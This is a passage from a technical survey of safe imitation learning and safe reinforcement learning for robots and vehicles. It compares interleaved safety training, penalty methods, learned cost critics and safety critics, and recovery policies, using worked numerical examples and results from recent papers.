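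Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, stopped adding the two aims together and gave each its own training steps. Their method needs a filter that projects each action onto the nearest safe one. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take one gradient step that moves the network's actions towards the expert's.
2. Compute the projection of each action the network now proposes. A safe action is its own projection.
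3. Take one gradient step that moves the network's actions towards those projections.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then start the next round.

The number of safety steps per round grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The expert's own actions don't have to be safe, because the filter supplies the safety information. After training, the network runs without the expert or the filter.

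### The bias of a finite penalty

The usual alternative is a single loss that adds a weighted penalty to the imitation error:

½(a − expert's action)² + ½λ(distance from a to the nearest safe action)²

Suppose the expert brakes at 3 m/s² in a state where safety requires at least 4. The best safe imitation is then exactly 4. At that point the penalty is zero and so is its slope, because the slope of a squared distance shrinks with the distance. The imitation term still has a slope of 1, so training moves the action down towards 3. It stops where the two slopes balance, at a − 3 = λ(4 − a), which gives

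a = 4 − 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 10 the car brakes at 3.91 m/s², and with λ = 100 it brakes at 3.99 m/s². No finite λ gets it to 4 m/s². Raising λ also requires smaller gradient steps, roughly in proportion to 1/(1 + λ), to keep training stable. At λ = 100 the network must therefore approach the expert's behaviour in steps about a hundred times smaller than with no penalty.

Interleaving avoids this trade-off. An imitation step might move the braking from 4 to 3.9. If each safety step then halves the shortfall, eight steps reduce it to about 0.0004, and more steps reduce it further without any change to the imitation step. Because each safety step reduces the shortfall by a constant factor, the number of steps needs to grow only logarithmically for the shortfall to approach zero.

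Behind a filter, any positive penalty was enough in theory because nothing in the task reward opposed it, but here the expert's unsafe action pulls against the penalty. The bias also depends on penalizing the squared distance. A penalty proportional to the distance keeps its full slope up to the boundary, so a large enough weight can hold the action there. Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa used roughly this kind of penalty for their obstacle.

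### Why the targets have to move

Computing the projections once per round would take less computation than recomputing them before every safety step. But a network shares its weights across all states, so it can't always produce the combination of projected actions.

In an extreme case, the network can't tell two states apart, so it gives the same action in both. Suppose it currently brakes at 3 m/s². State A requires at least 4, and any action is safe in state B, so the targets are 4 for A and 3 for B. If the targets stay fixed, training settles at 3.5, and the car remains unsafe in A however many safety steps follow. If training recomputes them, B's target moves with the network's action, since any action is safe there. Only A's target then changes the action, so braking rises to 4. The car then brakes harder in B than the task requires.

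Cao and Borrelli prove general versions of both results. With fixed targets, the violations vanish only if the network can represent the targets exactly. With recomputed targets, it is enough that each safety step consistently moves the actions in the direction of the corrections and not mostly sideways. Cloning a filtered expert differs from interleaving because the expert's actions are fixed targets, and any remaining fitting error can fall on the unsafe side of the boundary.

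They first tested the method on a problem with a known best solution. A network plans 20 moves of a point mass towards a target near the edge of its permitted range. With a combined loss, the trained network left the range in 49% of test runs at λ = 10, 10% at λ = 100 and 1% at λ = 1,000. Interleaving reduced the rate to between 0% and 1% with fewer gradient steps. Both methods used slightly tighter limits in training than in testing, which left a margin for small errors.

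### Racing without a filter

The main experiment used a simulated car on an L-shaped track. The expert was a model predictive controller that drove fast and not very safely, and DAgger collected the data over 300 rounds. During training, the filter tried up to 57 actions near the network's proposal. It accepted an action if it predicted that the car could then stay on the track for 15 steps by following a backup policy, which braked while steering to the centre line.

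Cao and Borrelli tested the final networks without a filter, from 120 starting points for each training run. An episode lasted up to 12 laps and counted as a violation if the car left the track or turned more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction. The penalty and interleaving rows below use a safety weight of 10. In the interleaved method, this weight sets the size of the safety steps.

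| Controller | Violating episodes | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 31 of 120 | 5.171 |
| Expert with the filter | 0 of 120 | 5.219 |
| Clone of the expert | 55 of 360 | 5.144 |
| Clone of the filtered expert | 24 of 360 | 5.189 |
| Combined loss | 149 of 720 | 5.209 |
| Combined loss, equal number of filter calls | 41 of 720 | 5.192 |
| Interleaved, fixed targets | 44 of 720 | 5.142 |
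| Interleaved, recomputed targets | 7 of 720 | 5.139 |

Safe examples alone did not make a safe policy. The filtered expert had no violations, but its clone had them in 6.7% of episodes, compared with 15.3% for the plain clone. It was also 0.045 seconds a lap slower than the plain clone. The interleaved method cut violations to 1.0% of episodes without losing speed. Its networks were 0.08 seconds a lap faster than the filtered expert, so in this task, using them without the filter would increase speed by about 1.5% but allow violations in 1% of episodes.

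The combined loss does better with a smaller weight. At its best setting, λ = 0.1, it matched the plain clone's speed and violated the constraint in 5.8% of episodes, about six times the interleaved rate. The interleaved method needs a large weight. At 1 or below, it violated the constraint in 12.7% of episodes because the safety steps were too small to finish their corrections in 300 rounds. It worked about equally well at 10 and 100, so it needs much less tuning.

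An average of 1% also hides differences between networks. Of the policies from the six training runs, four had no violations in 120 episodes, one had two, and one had five. An engineer deploys a single network, and even one with no violations in 120 episodes could still have a true failure rate of 2.5%.

The extra safety required more computation during training. Each safety step called the filter on 16 states, which could mean more than 900 short simulations, and by the end of training there were eight safety steps for every imitation step. Training was also unsafe, with nearly every test episode in the first 90 rounds ending in a violation, regardless of the method.

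### Where the improvement came from

The theory explains only part of the racing result. It covers a fixed set of training states, so it implies nothing about other states a car may reach. It also assumes that the safe actions in each state form a convex set and that actions can be projected onto it exactly, but the racing filter searched a non-convex set approximately.

The most serious mismatch is that dangerous states were rare. The filter changed the network's action in only 6% to 7.5% of the states used for safety steps. Because the weights are shared, correcting those few actions also changed all the others. States that needed no correction received 88% to 95% of each block's effect, measured as squared change. The actions therefore moved at an angle of about 70 degrees or more to the intended correction, and the proof that training ends near the best safe imitation does not hold at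 such angles. In the point-mass problem, where the method worked as predicted, about 70% of states needed correction. When Cao and Borrelli changed that problem so that only 1.5% did, additional safety steps stopped bringing the policy closer to the best answer.

To find out why interleaving still helped in racing, they trained a plain clone from scratch, with no safety steps, on the data DAgger had collected during an interleaved run. That clone violated in 13 of 360 episodes, close to the 9 of 360 for the interleaved policies it was compared with. A clone trained on data from an ordinary cloning run violated in 110 of 360. Most of the improvement therefore came through the data. Safety steps early in training changed where the car went, so the expert labelled different states, and imitating the expert in those states was much safer. The clone retrained on ordinary data violated at twice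 the rate of the original clones, so retraining itself adds variation, and nobody repeated the test with data from the combined loss. Other ways of steering the data collection might work equally well.

### Supplying the dangerous states directly

An engineer could deliberately generate dangerous states for the policy to learn from. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, did this for teams of robots crossing a shared space. A control barrier filter kept the robots from colliding during training, so the training data contained almost no near-collisions. The researchers therefore constructed states with robots close to, and moving towards, obstacles, walls or each other. They computed what the filter would do in each state and trained the policy to copy it. During training, the policy never had to act without the filter, and no run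 had a collision.

In the hardest setting, with three robots and four obstacles, a policy trained only on the filtered runs collided in 8% of episodes once the filter was off. Adding the artificial states reduced this to no collisions in 300 episodes. Across all settings, policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. Policies that observed the whole scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the hardest setting, because they cut through narrow gaps where the others waited.

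The ablations give some evidence that copying itself makes a policy safer. A policy that learned only by copying the filter in the artificial states, with no reward, also had no collisions in the hardest setting. With 16 robots, many more than in training, it collided in 2% of episodes, compared with 7% for the full method and 100% for the policies trained without the artificial states. It reached fewer of its goals, 92.6% compared with 99.6%, because a pure copy can't improve on the controller it imitates.

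Gadipudi and colleagues also show how a safety margin can absorb copying errors. For robots that set their velocity directly, if the policy never violates the barrier condition by more than ν, the barrier function h never falls below −ν/α. With α = 1 per second and an error of at most 0.05 m/s, a robot intrudes on its margin by at most 5 cm, no matter how long it runs, so a margin wider than 5 cm prevents collisions. The expert in the SD-DPC experiment had almost no such margin. The bound is useful only if the states sampled in training include the kinds the robots will encounter, because training measures the error only in those states.

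Copying lets these robots choose actions faster. The joint filter for 20 robots took 16.9 milliseconds per step, while each robot's network took 0.6 milliseconds regardless of team size. In 17 of 18 flights without a filter, using up to five real Crazyflie drones at a time, every drone reached its goal without contact.

Other recent work keeps a safety filter at run time where computing limits allow. *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) trained a small network to bring a spacecraft close to a target. Plain cloning broke one of the constraints. Adding the barrier conditions to the loss during DAgger reduced the violations, and the deployed system still had a safety filter after the network. In the simulated racing in *VIGOR-MPC* (2026), a network that directly copied the teacher's controls satisfied the constraints much less reliably than a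 system that learned from the same teacher but let a model predictive controller choose the final action. Cao and Borrelli also recommend a run-time filter as a fallback for their own policies.

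## What do learned cost critics and safety critics measure?

A run-time filter needs an accurate model of the machine, a barrier function or a backup controller that engineers have analysed. Engineers may have none of these for a humanoid on rough ground or an arm made of soft silicone. They can instead train a critic, a network that learns from past runs to predict how dangerous an action is. Critics differ in what they predict, and some give a low danger score to a machine that is certain to crash.

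### Total cost, chance of failure and worst margin

A critic Q(s, a) predicts what will happen if the machine takes action a in state s and then follows some policy. Training uses a recursive equation to make successive predictions agree with one another, so nobody has to supply the right answer for each case. In the equation, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action taken there.

A cost critic predicts the expected discounted cost:

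Q(s, a) = c(s) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here c(s) is the cost of the current state. The discount γ is just below 1, so a cost k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, which keeps totals finite on long runs.

One kind of safety critic predicts the discounted probability of failure:

Q(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure, and γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ] otherwise

The margin critic introduced earlier predicts the worst margin still to come. For a given policy, without discounting or chance, its equation is

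Q(s, a) = min{ ℓ(s), Q(s′, a′) }

where ℓ(s) is again the present margin.

Suppose the wall in the car example is a painted line that the car must not cross. The car is 30 m from the line at 20 m/s, with the brakes fully on. It crosses the line after two seconds, or 20 steps, and stops 10 m beyond it after another 20 steps. Without discounting, a cost of 1 for each step beyond the line adds up to 20, the probability of failure is 1, and the worst margin is −10 m. If the episode ended at the first violation, the total cost would also be 1, and the first two critics would predict the same value.

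The margin also carries information about near misses. If the car stops 5 cm short of the line, the margin critic trains on a value of 5 cm, while the other two critics train on zero, as they would if the car had stopped 50 m short. But the designer has to supply a way to measure the margin.

### The price of a violation

Cost critics mainly serve to train policies under an expected-cost constraint, which caps the average total cost. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual form of the problem:

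min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of J_r(π) − λ( J_c(π) − d )

Here J_r is the expected reward of policy π, J_c is its expected cost and d is the budget. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty, in units of reward, for each unit of cost. Training adjusts the policy to increase J_r − λJ_c. It also raises λ while the policy exceeds its budget and lowers λ, though never below zero, while the policy is under budget. The designer therefore sets a budget instead of guessing the right penalty. Engineers then deploy only the policy, without the multiplier or the cost critic, so the constraint adds no computation when the policy chooses an action.

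Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route that earns 100 points with a 5% chance of one violation, or a slow route that earns 80 points with none. The budget is 0.01 violations per run. The fast route is worth more if the penalty per violation is below 400 points, and the slow route is worth more if it is above 400. The best policy within the budget takes the fast route on one run in five. It averages 84 points and has a violation in one run in a hundred, which uses the whole budget. These violations are part of the optimal solution, not a result of poor training, because the budget allows them and the fast route earns more points. If the policy can't mix the two routes in the right proportion, the penalty may swing above and below 400 during training as the policy switches routes, and the result depends on when training stops.

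Constrained policy optimization, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, also enforces the budget on average but controls each update more tightly. It picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those close to the current policy whose predicted cost is within the budget. These predictions come from data that the current policy gathered, so the new policy can still exceed the budget.

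Errors in the cost critic do more harm when a policy learns entirely from recorded data. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on 26 simulated driving and robot tasks. A standard Lagrangian method exceeded its budget on 25 of them, and its average cost in the three groups of tasks was 12.6, 10.6 and 7.5 times the budget. This is probably because the multiplier could respond only to the critic's estimate of the cost. If the critic underestimates the cost, the multiplier stays too low, and there are no trial runs to reveal the error.

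Their own method, FOCAL, uses a margin critic and stayed within budget on every task. But the benchmark's budget only limits the average cost per episode, to 5 or 10 depending on the task. FOCAL passed one task, in which a four-legged robot runs in a circle, with an average cost of 3.8 per episode.

### A threshold on the chance of failure

A critic can also screen individual actions as the machine runs. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning, or SQRL. The agent first practises where failures are tolerable, for example in a simulator or at low speed, and trains a critic to predict the discounted probability of failure. It then learns a harder task while the critic screens its actions. In each state, the policy generates several candidate actions, and the program discards those whose predicted failure probability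 exceeds a threshold ε. It picks from the rest, favouring actions to which the policy assigns higher probability. If none remain, it takes the candidate with the lowest predicted failure probability.

In simulation, a four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 m/s used the critic while learning to walk at 0.4 m/s, and it fell about 5% of the time. Without the critic, it fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with two lava pits, the agent fell into one 1% of the time. It went the long way around the pits when the threshold was 0.05 and between them when it was 0.2. When a robot hand had to turn a cube, the critic reduced drops, but an agent without it performed the task better.

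Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted failure probability stays at or below ε, under four assumptions that they don't make in their experiments:

- The critic is exact for every state and action the agent experiences.
- The practice data covers every state and action in the later task.
- An action that can lead directly to a failure state does so with a probability above ε.
- Every state that is not itself a failure has an action that leads to another such state.

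The last assumption excludes most machines with momentum, because a speeding car one step from the wall has no such action.

Even a perfect critic can give a low score to a crash that is sure to happen, because it discounts future failures. With γ = 0.95, a crash that is sure to happen in 50 steps scores 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, which is about the same as the score for an 8% chance of crashing on the next step. If the policy may take any action that scores below 0.1, the critic will miss every such crash that is 45 or more steps away.

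This matters when failure can become unavoidable long before it happens. The car from the earlier examples makes ten decisions a second and brakes at 5 m/s². From 20 m/s it stops within four seconds, so any crash under full braking happens within 40 steps, and the score is at least 0.95⁴⁰, or 0.13, which is above the threshold of 0.1. From 30 m/s it needs 90 m to stop. If it starts braking 89 m from the wall, it crashes after 5.4 seconds. The score at the start is about 0.06, so the action passes even though no action can prevent the crash. The score doesn't exceed 0.1 until about a second later.

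A discount of 0.99 would extend the range of the same threshold to 229 steps, but predictions so far ahead are harder to learn. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, measured this trade-off on a simulated four-legged robot. Their critic predicts whether the robot will fall within a fixed number of steps. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall. With a horizon of one step, the warnings came too late for the filter to help much. With 50 steps, the critic tended to overestimate the danger on unfamiliar ground, and the resulting corrections lowered the robot's return and sometimes caused more falls.

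### Learning the worst margin ahead

The problem with the undiscounted margin equation is instead that it can have many solutions. Suppose a car stays parked 10 m from a wall. Its next state is the same as its present one, so the equation reduces to V = min{10, V}, which any value up to 10 satisfies. A network that initially predicts −5 can go on predicting −5 forever, making the parked car look as though it is about to crash.

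Fisac and colleagues removed the ambiguity in 2019 with the discounted safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }

As before, f(s, a) is the state that action a leads to. For the parked car, the only solution is now V = 10. More generally, each update shrinks the distance between any two candidate solutions to at most γ times its previous value. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies this property as the condition for standard learning algorithms to converge on a single answer. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true worst margin, so designers usually raise γ during training.

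For any fixed γ below 1, discounting can still hide a distant failure. Suppose the margin is +1 until a certain crash and −1 at the crash. The discounted value k steps before the crash is 1 − 2γᵏ. This is positive from 14 steps away with γ = 0.95 and from 69 steps away with γ = 0.99, so a filter that accepts every positive value would miss the crash. The example is extreme, because a real margin usually shrinks as the machine approaches an obstacle. But when the only signal is whether the machine has failed, the designer must choose the margins for safe and failed states. Keswani and colleagues make a violation 25 times as large as the margin of a safe state. With γ = 0.99, this keeps the value negative for up to 324 steps before a certain violation. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) instead reformulates the discounted equation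 so that its solution still describes which states the system can reach.

Rao and colleagues use the margin to limit how much reward can count. In their equation, an action's value depends on the smaller of the reward still to come and the policy's own safety value. Extra reward therefore can't make up for a poor margin, whereas under a Lagrange multiplier enough reward can outweigh a violation. For problems with finitely many states, they prove that the converged policy earns as much reward as possible while staying safe at all times. With neural networks, they report close to zero violations in simulated control tasks. The designer must scale the margin to match the size of the task's rewards.

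### Cancelling the discount

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, keep the ordinary equation for expected reward and change the reward. Each safe step earns between 0 and 1 point, with more for being further from danger. If the machine enters the failure region at step t, it loses

1 / ( γᵗ (1 − γ) )

points. Discounting multiplies this penalty by γᵗ, so from the start of the run it is always worth 1/(1 − γ), however late the failure comes. With γ = 0.95 that is 20 points, and the safe steps before a failure can never add up to as much. A run that ends in failure therefore has a negative total, and a run that stays safe has a positive one. In theory, a threshold of zero separates the two exactly.

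The penalties grow quickly, though. With γ = 0.95, the penalty is about 260 for failing at step 50 and about 570,000 for failing at step 200. Sue and colleagues limit episode length to keep the penalties bounded. When the critic's value for a proposed action is at or below the threshold, the filter replaces that action with the highest-valued one.

They tested the filter on a simulated car that had to reach a goal without leaving a square or entering a circle in the middle, which lay on the direct route. Each result is an average over ten training runs, and they measured safety over 100 test episodes.

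| Method | Average return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive training | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | −2.1 | 100% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 2.8 | 100% |
| Learned filter | 7.1 | 100% |

The filter had the highest return among the methods without violations, although returns varied widely between training runs. The Lagrangian policy also had no violations, so a constraint on average cost can produce a policy with no violations in tests, even though a budget above zero allows some.

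The filter's perfect record depended on tuning its threshold. The theory prescribes a threshold of zero, but Sue and colleagues used 67.38, which they found by trying different values. The theory assumes an exact critic, and they acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold without one. The filter also worked with policies that had not trained alongside it, including one that acted at random. Only one of these policies had any violations, in 1.2% of episodes.

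They then used the method on a real silicone limb that bends when electric current heats metal coils inside it. The filter had to keep the bend below 30°, but the simulator used to train it had a typical error of about 15°. With the threshold raised to 90, the limb stayed within the limit during a fixed sequence of commands that would otherwise have bent it too far. The high threshold made the filter very cautious, and one command sequence gives little idea of how often the filter would fail.

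### Why critics underestimate danger

A good policy rarely fails, so it produces little data about failure. If it fails once in 1,000 episodes of 500 steps, the data contain one failure in half a million steps, and a critic that predicted safety everywhere would almost always be right. As a policy improves during training, the critic can also lose its ability to recognise failures the policy no longer produces. Ju and colleagues therefore store the steps that led to falls separately and draw 80% of each training batch from them. A critic trained this way overestimates how often failures happen, so its output ranks states by danger better than it estimates the probability of failure. The designer has to account for this when setting the threshold.

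A critic's predictions also depend on the policy that gathered the data. At 45 m from the wall and 20 m/s, the car has 5 m to spare. A critic trained on recordings of a reckless driver who usually crashes from there will give the state a high failure probability, while one trained on a cautious driver will give it a low probability, which will be wrong for a faster policy. Srinivasan and colleagues faced this problem because their early policies were nearly random, and crashes that followed sensible actions made those actions look dangerous. They trained the critic on new runs in which it was already screening the actions. This makes the predictions less pessimistic but also makes them specific to the screened policy.

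In theory, a margin critic that assumes the safest action at every later step doesn't depend on the driver's habits, but in practice it has to compare actions that nobody tried. When it picks the action with the best predicted margin, it tends to pick one whose margin it has overestimated, and the error carries over into its prediction for the previous state. Keswani and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating the best margin only from actions in the recordings.

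The same selection effect occurs when a policy uses the critic. FOCAL generates 16 candidate actions, discards those that the critic classifies as unsafe and takes the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. Suppose all 16 are dangerous and the critic has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous action passes is 56%. With 100 candidates, it is 99.4%. Errors on similar actions are usually related, so the real figures would be lower, but even if the critic rejects 95% of dangerous actions, the policy can still select one much more than 5% of the time. Training has a similar effect because it shifts the policy towards actions the critic scores well, including those whose risk it underestimates.

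### Overestimating danger on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, respond by training the critic to exaggerate. Their critic predicts the probability of failure, and its training minimises the sum of two terms:

α × (average prediction for recorded actions − average prediction for the policy's actions) + ½ × (error in the recursive equation)²

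The first term raises the predicted risk of actions that the current policy favours and lowers it for actions in the recordings. This makes actions that the policy favours but has rarely tried look more dangerous, by an amount that the weight α controls. During training, the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions and accepts one only if its predicted risk is below a threshold. Training also uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the policy's predicted risk within a budget χ.

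They prove that after each update, with high probability,

chance of failure ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

The term ζ is the error in measuring the old policy's failure rate from a limited number of runs, and Δ is how much the critic overestimates risk on average. The last term accounts for the change in policy, where δ limits the size of each update and ε_C is the largest change in risk that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. The proof also assumes that each update solves its constrained problem exactly.

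The bound can be too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, the last term is about 140, while a probability can't exceed 1. The critic would have to overestimate risk by an average of 1.4, also more than 1, to cancel that term. Much smaller updates would tighten the bound but slow learning.

The guarantee that the critic overestimates risk also holds only on average. Suppose a critic overstates the risk by 0.1 in 99 states and understates it by 0.9 in one. It still overstates risk on average, but a policy may head for the one state where the risk is badly understated. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) makes this point about conservative critics in comparing them with other kinds. It also compares learned critics with the true safe set of a simple moving mass. SQRL's critic identified most of the safe states, but its performance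 depended heavily on the chosen threshold.

Across five simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the conservative critic cut failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. Constrained policy optimization also eventually reached a failure rate near zero, but took longer. Rewards grew more slowly under stricter budgets. Even with a budget of zero, agents failed quite often early in training, because the critic had to be trained on failures before it could predict them. Ju and colleagues train five critics and average the most pessimistic predictions, which matters most in unfamiliar states, where the critics disagree.

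### How often current critics miss danger

Three papers from 2026 measured how often critics classified dangerous situations as safe. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict falls and collisions for a Unitree G1 humanoid. They compared their method with the discounted safety Bellman equation, which uses the safety margin at one step and the critic's prediction for the next. With that equation, a fall affects the predictions for earlier steps only one step at a time. Their method takes the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps, about 100 on average, before using the critic's prediction.

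| Critic | Test | Dangerous cases classified as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, one step | Simulated humanoid | 49% to 60% |
| Chen and colleagues, one step | Real humanoid | 45% and 72% |
| Chen and colleagues, many steps | Simulated humanoid | 0.2% to 6.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, many steps | Real humanoid | 20% and 31% |
| Keswani and colleagues | Three simulated tasks | 12.5% to 25.7% |
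| Ju and colleagues | Simulated four-legged robot, flat ground | 8.0% |
| Ju and colleagues | Simulated four-legged robot, uneven ground | 17.6% |

The rows measure slightly different things. Chen and colleagues count every state that precedes a failure, however early, while Ju and colleagues count only the last five steps before a fall, a tenth of a second, when the danger should be easiest to recognise. An earlier type of fall predictor missed more falls in the same test, 16.8% on flat ground and 24.8% on uneven ground, but raised fewer false alarms. Ju and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of only about 60% for both predictors, which is hard to reconcile with their low error rates, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

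Keswani and colleagues measured their critic on the actions FOCAL took after screening, so the figures partly reflect how the policy chose among actions the critic approved. They also reflect the policy's later mistakes, because an action counts as dangerous if any violation follows it in the episode. The critic wrongly flagged 9% to 32% of safe steps, so a stricter threshold would have rejected even more safe actions.

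Missing a dangerous state matters less if the critic detects the danger a few steps later, while the machine can still recover. In simulation, though, the one-step critic's first warning left only about 22% of the available time before the failure, compared with at least 98% for the many-step critic. Both trained for 2,000 updates, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. When Chen and colleagues cut their method's look-ahead to one step, it missed 47% to 60% of dangerous states, about as many as the standard equation.

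On the real robot, the many-step critic gave much less warning, 81% of the available time for falls and 74% for collisions. Chen and colleagues also trained a critic directly on the recorded outcome of each simulated run, which avoids the recursive equation. It missed at most 2.7% of dangerous states in simulation, but 20% and 23% on the real robot. Most of the remaining misses on the real robot therefore probably came from differences between the simulator and the robot, which a better training equation would not remove.

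## Can a learned recovery policy replace a verified backup controller?

When a critic rejects an action, the machine needs another that leads away from danger. A learned recovery policy can supply one when nobody has a proven backup manoeuvre for that machine, but it may fail in the states where it has to take over.

### One policy for the task, another for danger

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, gave this design the form that many later systems follow. Their task policy pursues reward and ignores the constraint. A safety critic Q predicts the discounted probability of failure, and a threshold ε decides which policy acts:

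action = the task policy's proposal a if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and the recovery policy's action otherwise

The recovery policy learns to choose actions that minimize Q. Q predicts failures of the combined system, because the task policy never runs without the recovery policy.

Both safety parts train on recorded violations before the task policy starts to learn. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task where a gripper had to lift one block without toppling its neighbours, they drove the gripper towards the block and added noise to its movements. Of the 20,000 steps recorded for the block task, 363 contained a violation. The method still needs violations, but a person can choose when and how they happen. Without this pretraining the system did much worse, though 1,000 recorded steps were enough on the block task.

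When the recovery policy overrides the task policy's proposed action, the task policy's training data contain the proposed action instead of the one executed. The task policy can then learn the consequences of its own proposals, as in the filtered decision process described earlier. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed the task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods on six simulated tasks, scoring each by its number of successes divided by its number of violations during training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to use only camera images to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles, the ratio was three times as high over three training runs. Doubling the successes improves this score as much as halving the violations, so it doesn't measure how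 often a finished system would fail.

On the block task, the recovery policy was already in control in 95% to 98% of the violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to avoid it. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy wasn't in control in any of the violations, so the critic had failed to detect the danger.

Some of the warnings on the block task may have come too late. One version used a discount of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.35, so even an exact critic would flag a failure that was certain to happen only within six steps of it. In a simulated maze, with a discount of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, the warning would come only within two steps. That may be enough for a point moving through a maze, but the car in the earlier examples needs 40 steps to stop from 20 m/s. A higher discount gives earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that raising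 it too far made safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart.

### The work in one decision

In Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues train two copies of a small critic network and use the higher prediction, so checking a proposed action takes two passes. If the higher prediction is within the threshold, the robot executes the action with no further computation for the constraint.

If the prediction is too high, the program has to find another action. The simplest version runs the recovery network once. Another version instead plans with a learned model of the dynamics. It tries 400 action sequences in each of five rounds and uses the critic to score every predicted step. The block task uses 15-step sequences, so choosing a single action takes at least 30,000 predicted steps. This version did much better on the block task than the recovery network, so the best-performing design moved only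 part of the computation into training.

A learned check isn't always faster than an engineered one. Shithil and Liu (2026) extended Recovery RL in *SEVI* and tested it on a robot arm that plugs in a USB connector. Their critic, which takes two camera images as input, took 2.6 milliseconds per decision. In Kim and colleagues' driving and navigation tasks, simulating one backup manoeuvre took 1.3 milliseconds on average. This comparison is rough because the hardware and tasks differ. The critic's main advantage is that it works without an explicit model of the camera images, the contacts and the connector.

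### Learned filters at deployment

Several systems from 2026 keep a learned filter running after training. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, did away with the switch. Their filter F is a network that takes the state and the proposed action a, and outputs a corrected action. Its training minimises

‖F(s, a) − a‖² + λ max{ 0, H(s, F(s, a)) + δ }

The critic H predicts the worst future harm, where a positive value means a violation, and δ is a safety margin. The first term keeps corrections small, and the second penalises corrected actions that are unsafe according to the critic. The filter is therefore an amortized version of the projection that a control barrier filter computes at every step. If no action is safe, a large λ pushes the output towards the action with the least predicted harm.

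At deployment, each decision takes one pass through the task policy and one through the filter, without the critic. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the filter network with a search that used the critic to score 1,025 random actions. Each decision took 18 times as long, and the share of safe runs in a simulated driving task fell from 100% to 96.9%. This may be because a search through so many actions finds some that the critic wrongly accepts.

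The main test used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, which had to keep its whole body out of zones representing people. With the learned filter, the robot entered a zone twice in 4,096 walks and kept 97% of the reward that an unfiltered policy earned. A barrier filter based on a simplified model of the robot was equally safe but kept only 90% of the reward. When the robot was also pushed, failures rose to 14.6% of runs with the learned filter and 16.7% with the barrier filter. A more cautious setting of the barrier filter failed in 15.5% of runs, and its difference from the learned filter could be due to chance. Some pushes may make a violation unavoidable, but nobody knows how many. After a hard push, the learned controller sacrificed the robot's balance and made it fall away from the zone. The same happened on a real robot, but Zhang and colleagues didn't collect failure statistics there.

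They also restate Oh and colleagues' theorem on perfect filters as a lemma for their own design, but note that the lemma doesn't guarantee the deployed controller, because the learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* keeps its critic at run time. When the critic rejects a proposed action, the filter takes a fixed number of gradient steps to search for the nearest action the critic accepts. If it finds none, a learned fallback policy acts. The critic and the fallback train together against a simulated opponent that tries to cause failures. The game is a race between two four-legged robots, each trying to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

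The system won 76.5% of its simulated games and violated the constraint in 10.0%. Its eight competitors were policies from four other training methods, each with and without the same filter. One filtered competitor violated the constraint slightly less often, in 8.5% of games, but won only 44.6%. Against a human opponent, the system violated the constraint in two of ten trials as attacker and one of ten as defender. The best competing attacker violated it in four. One competing defender had no violations, but it wandered across the field and never stopped the human.

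*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trained one critic and one recovery policy for several kinds of two-armed robot in simulation. A conventional planner moved the arms without accounting for an added obstacle, and the recovery policy took over when the critic predicted a collision. This filter reduced collisions on average, even on robots absent from its training, but on one of those robots the collision rate rose from 51.6% to 56.0%. The filter also reduced task success from 32.2% to 23.7% on robots used in training, and to 29.4% on new ones.

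The following table gives the share of simulated runs with a violation. For the game, the figures without a filter come from policies trained by other methods.

| System | Test | Without a filter | With the learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Humanoid walking | 19.6% | 0.05% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Humanoid after a push | 78.5% | 14.6% |
| *Turning Safety into Competence* | Game between two robots | 15.8% to 34.7% | 10.0% |
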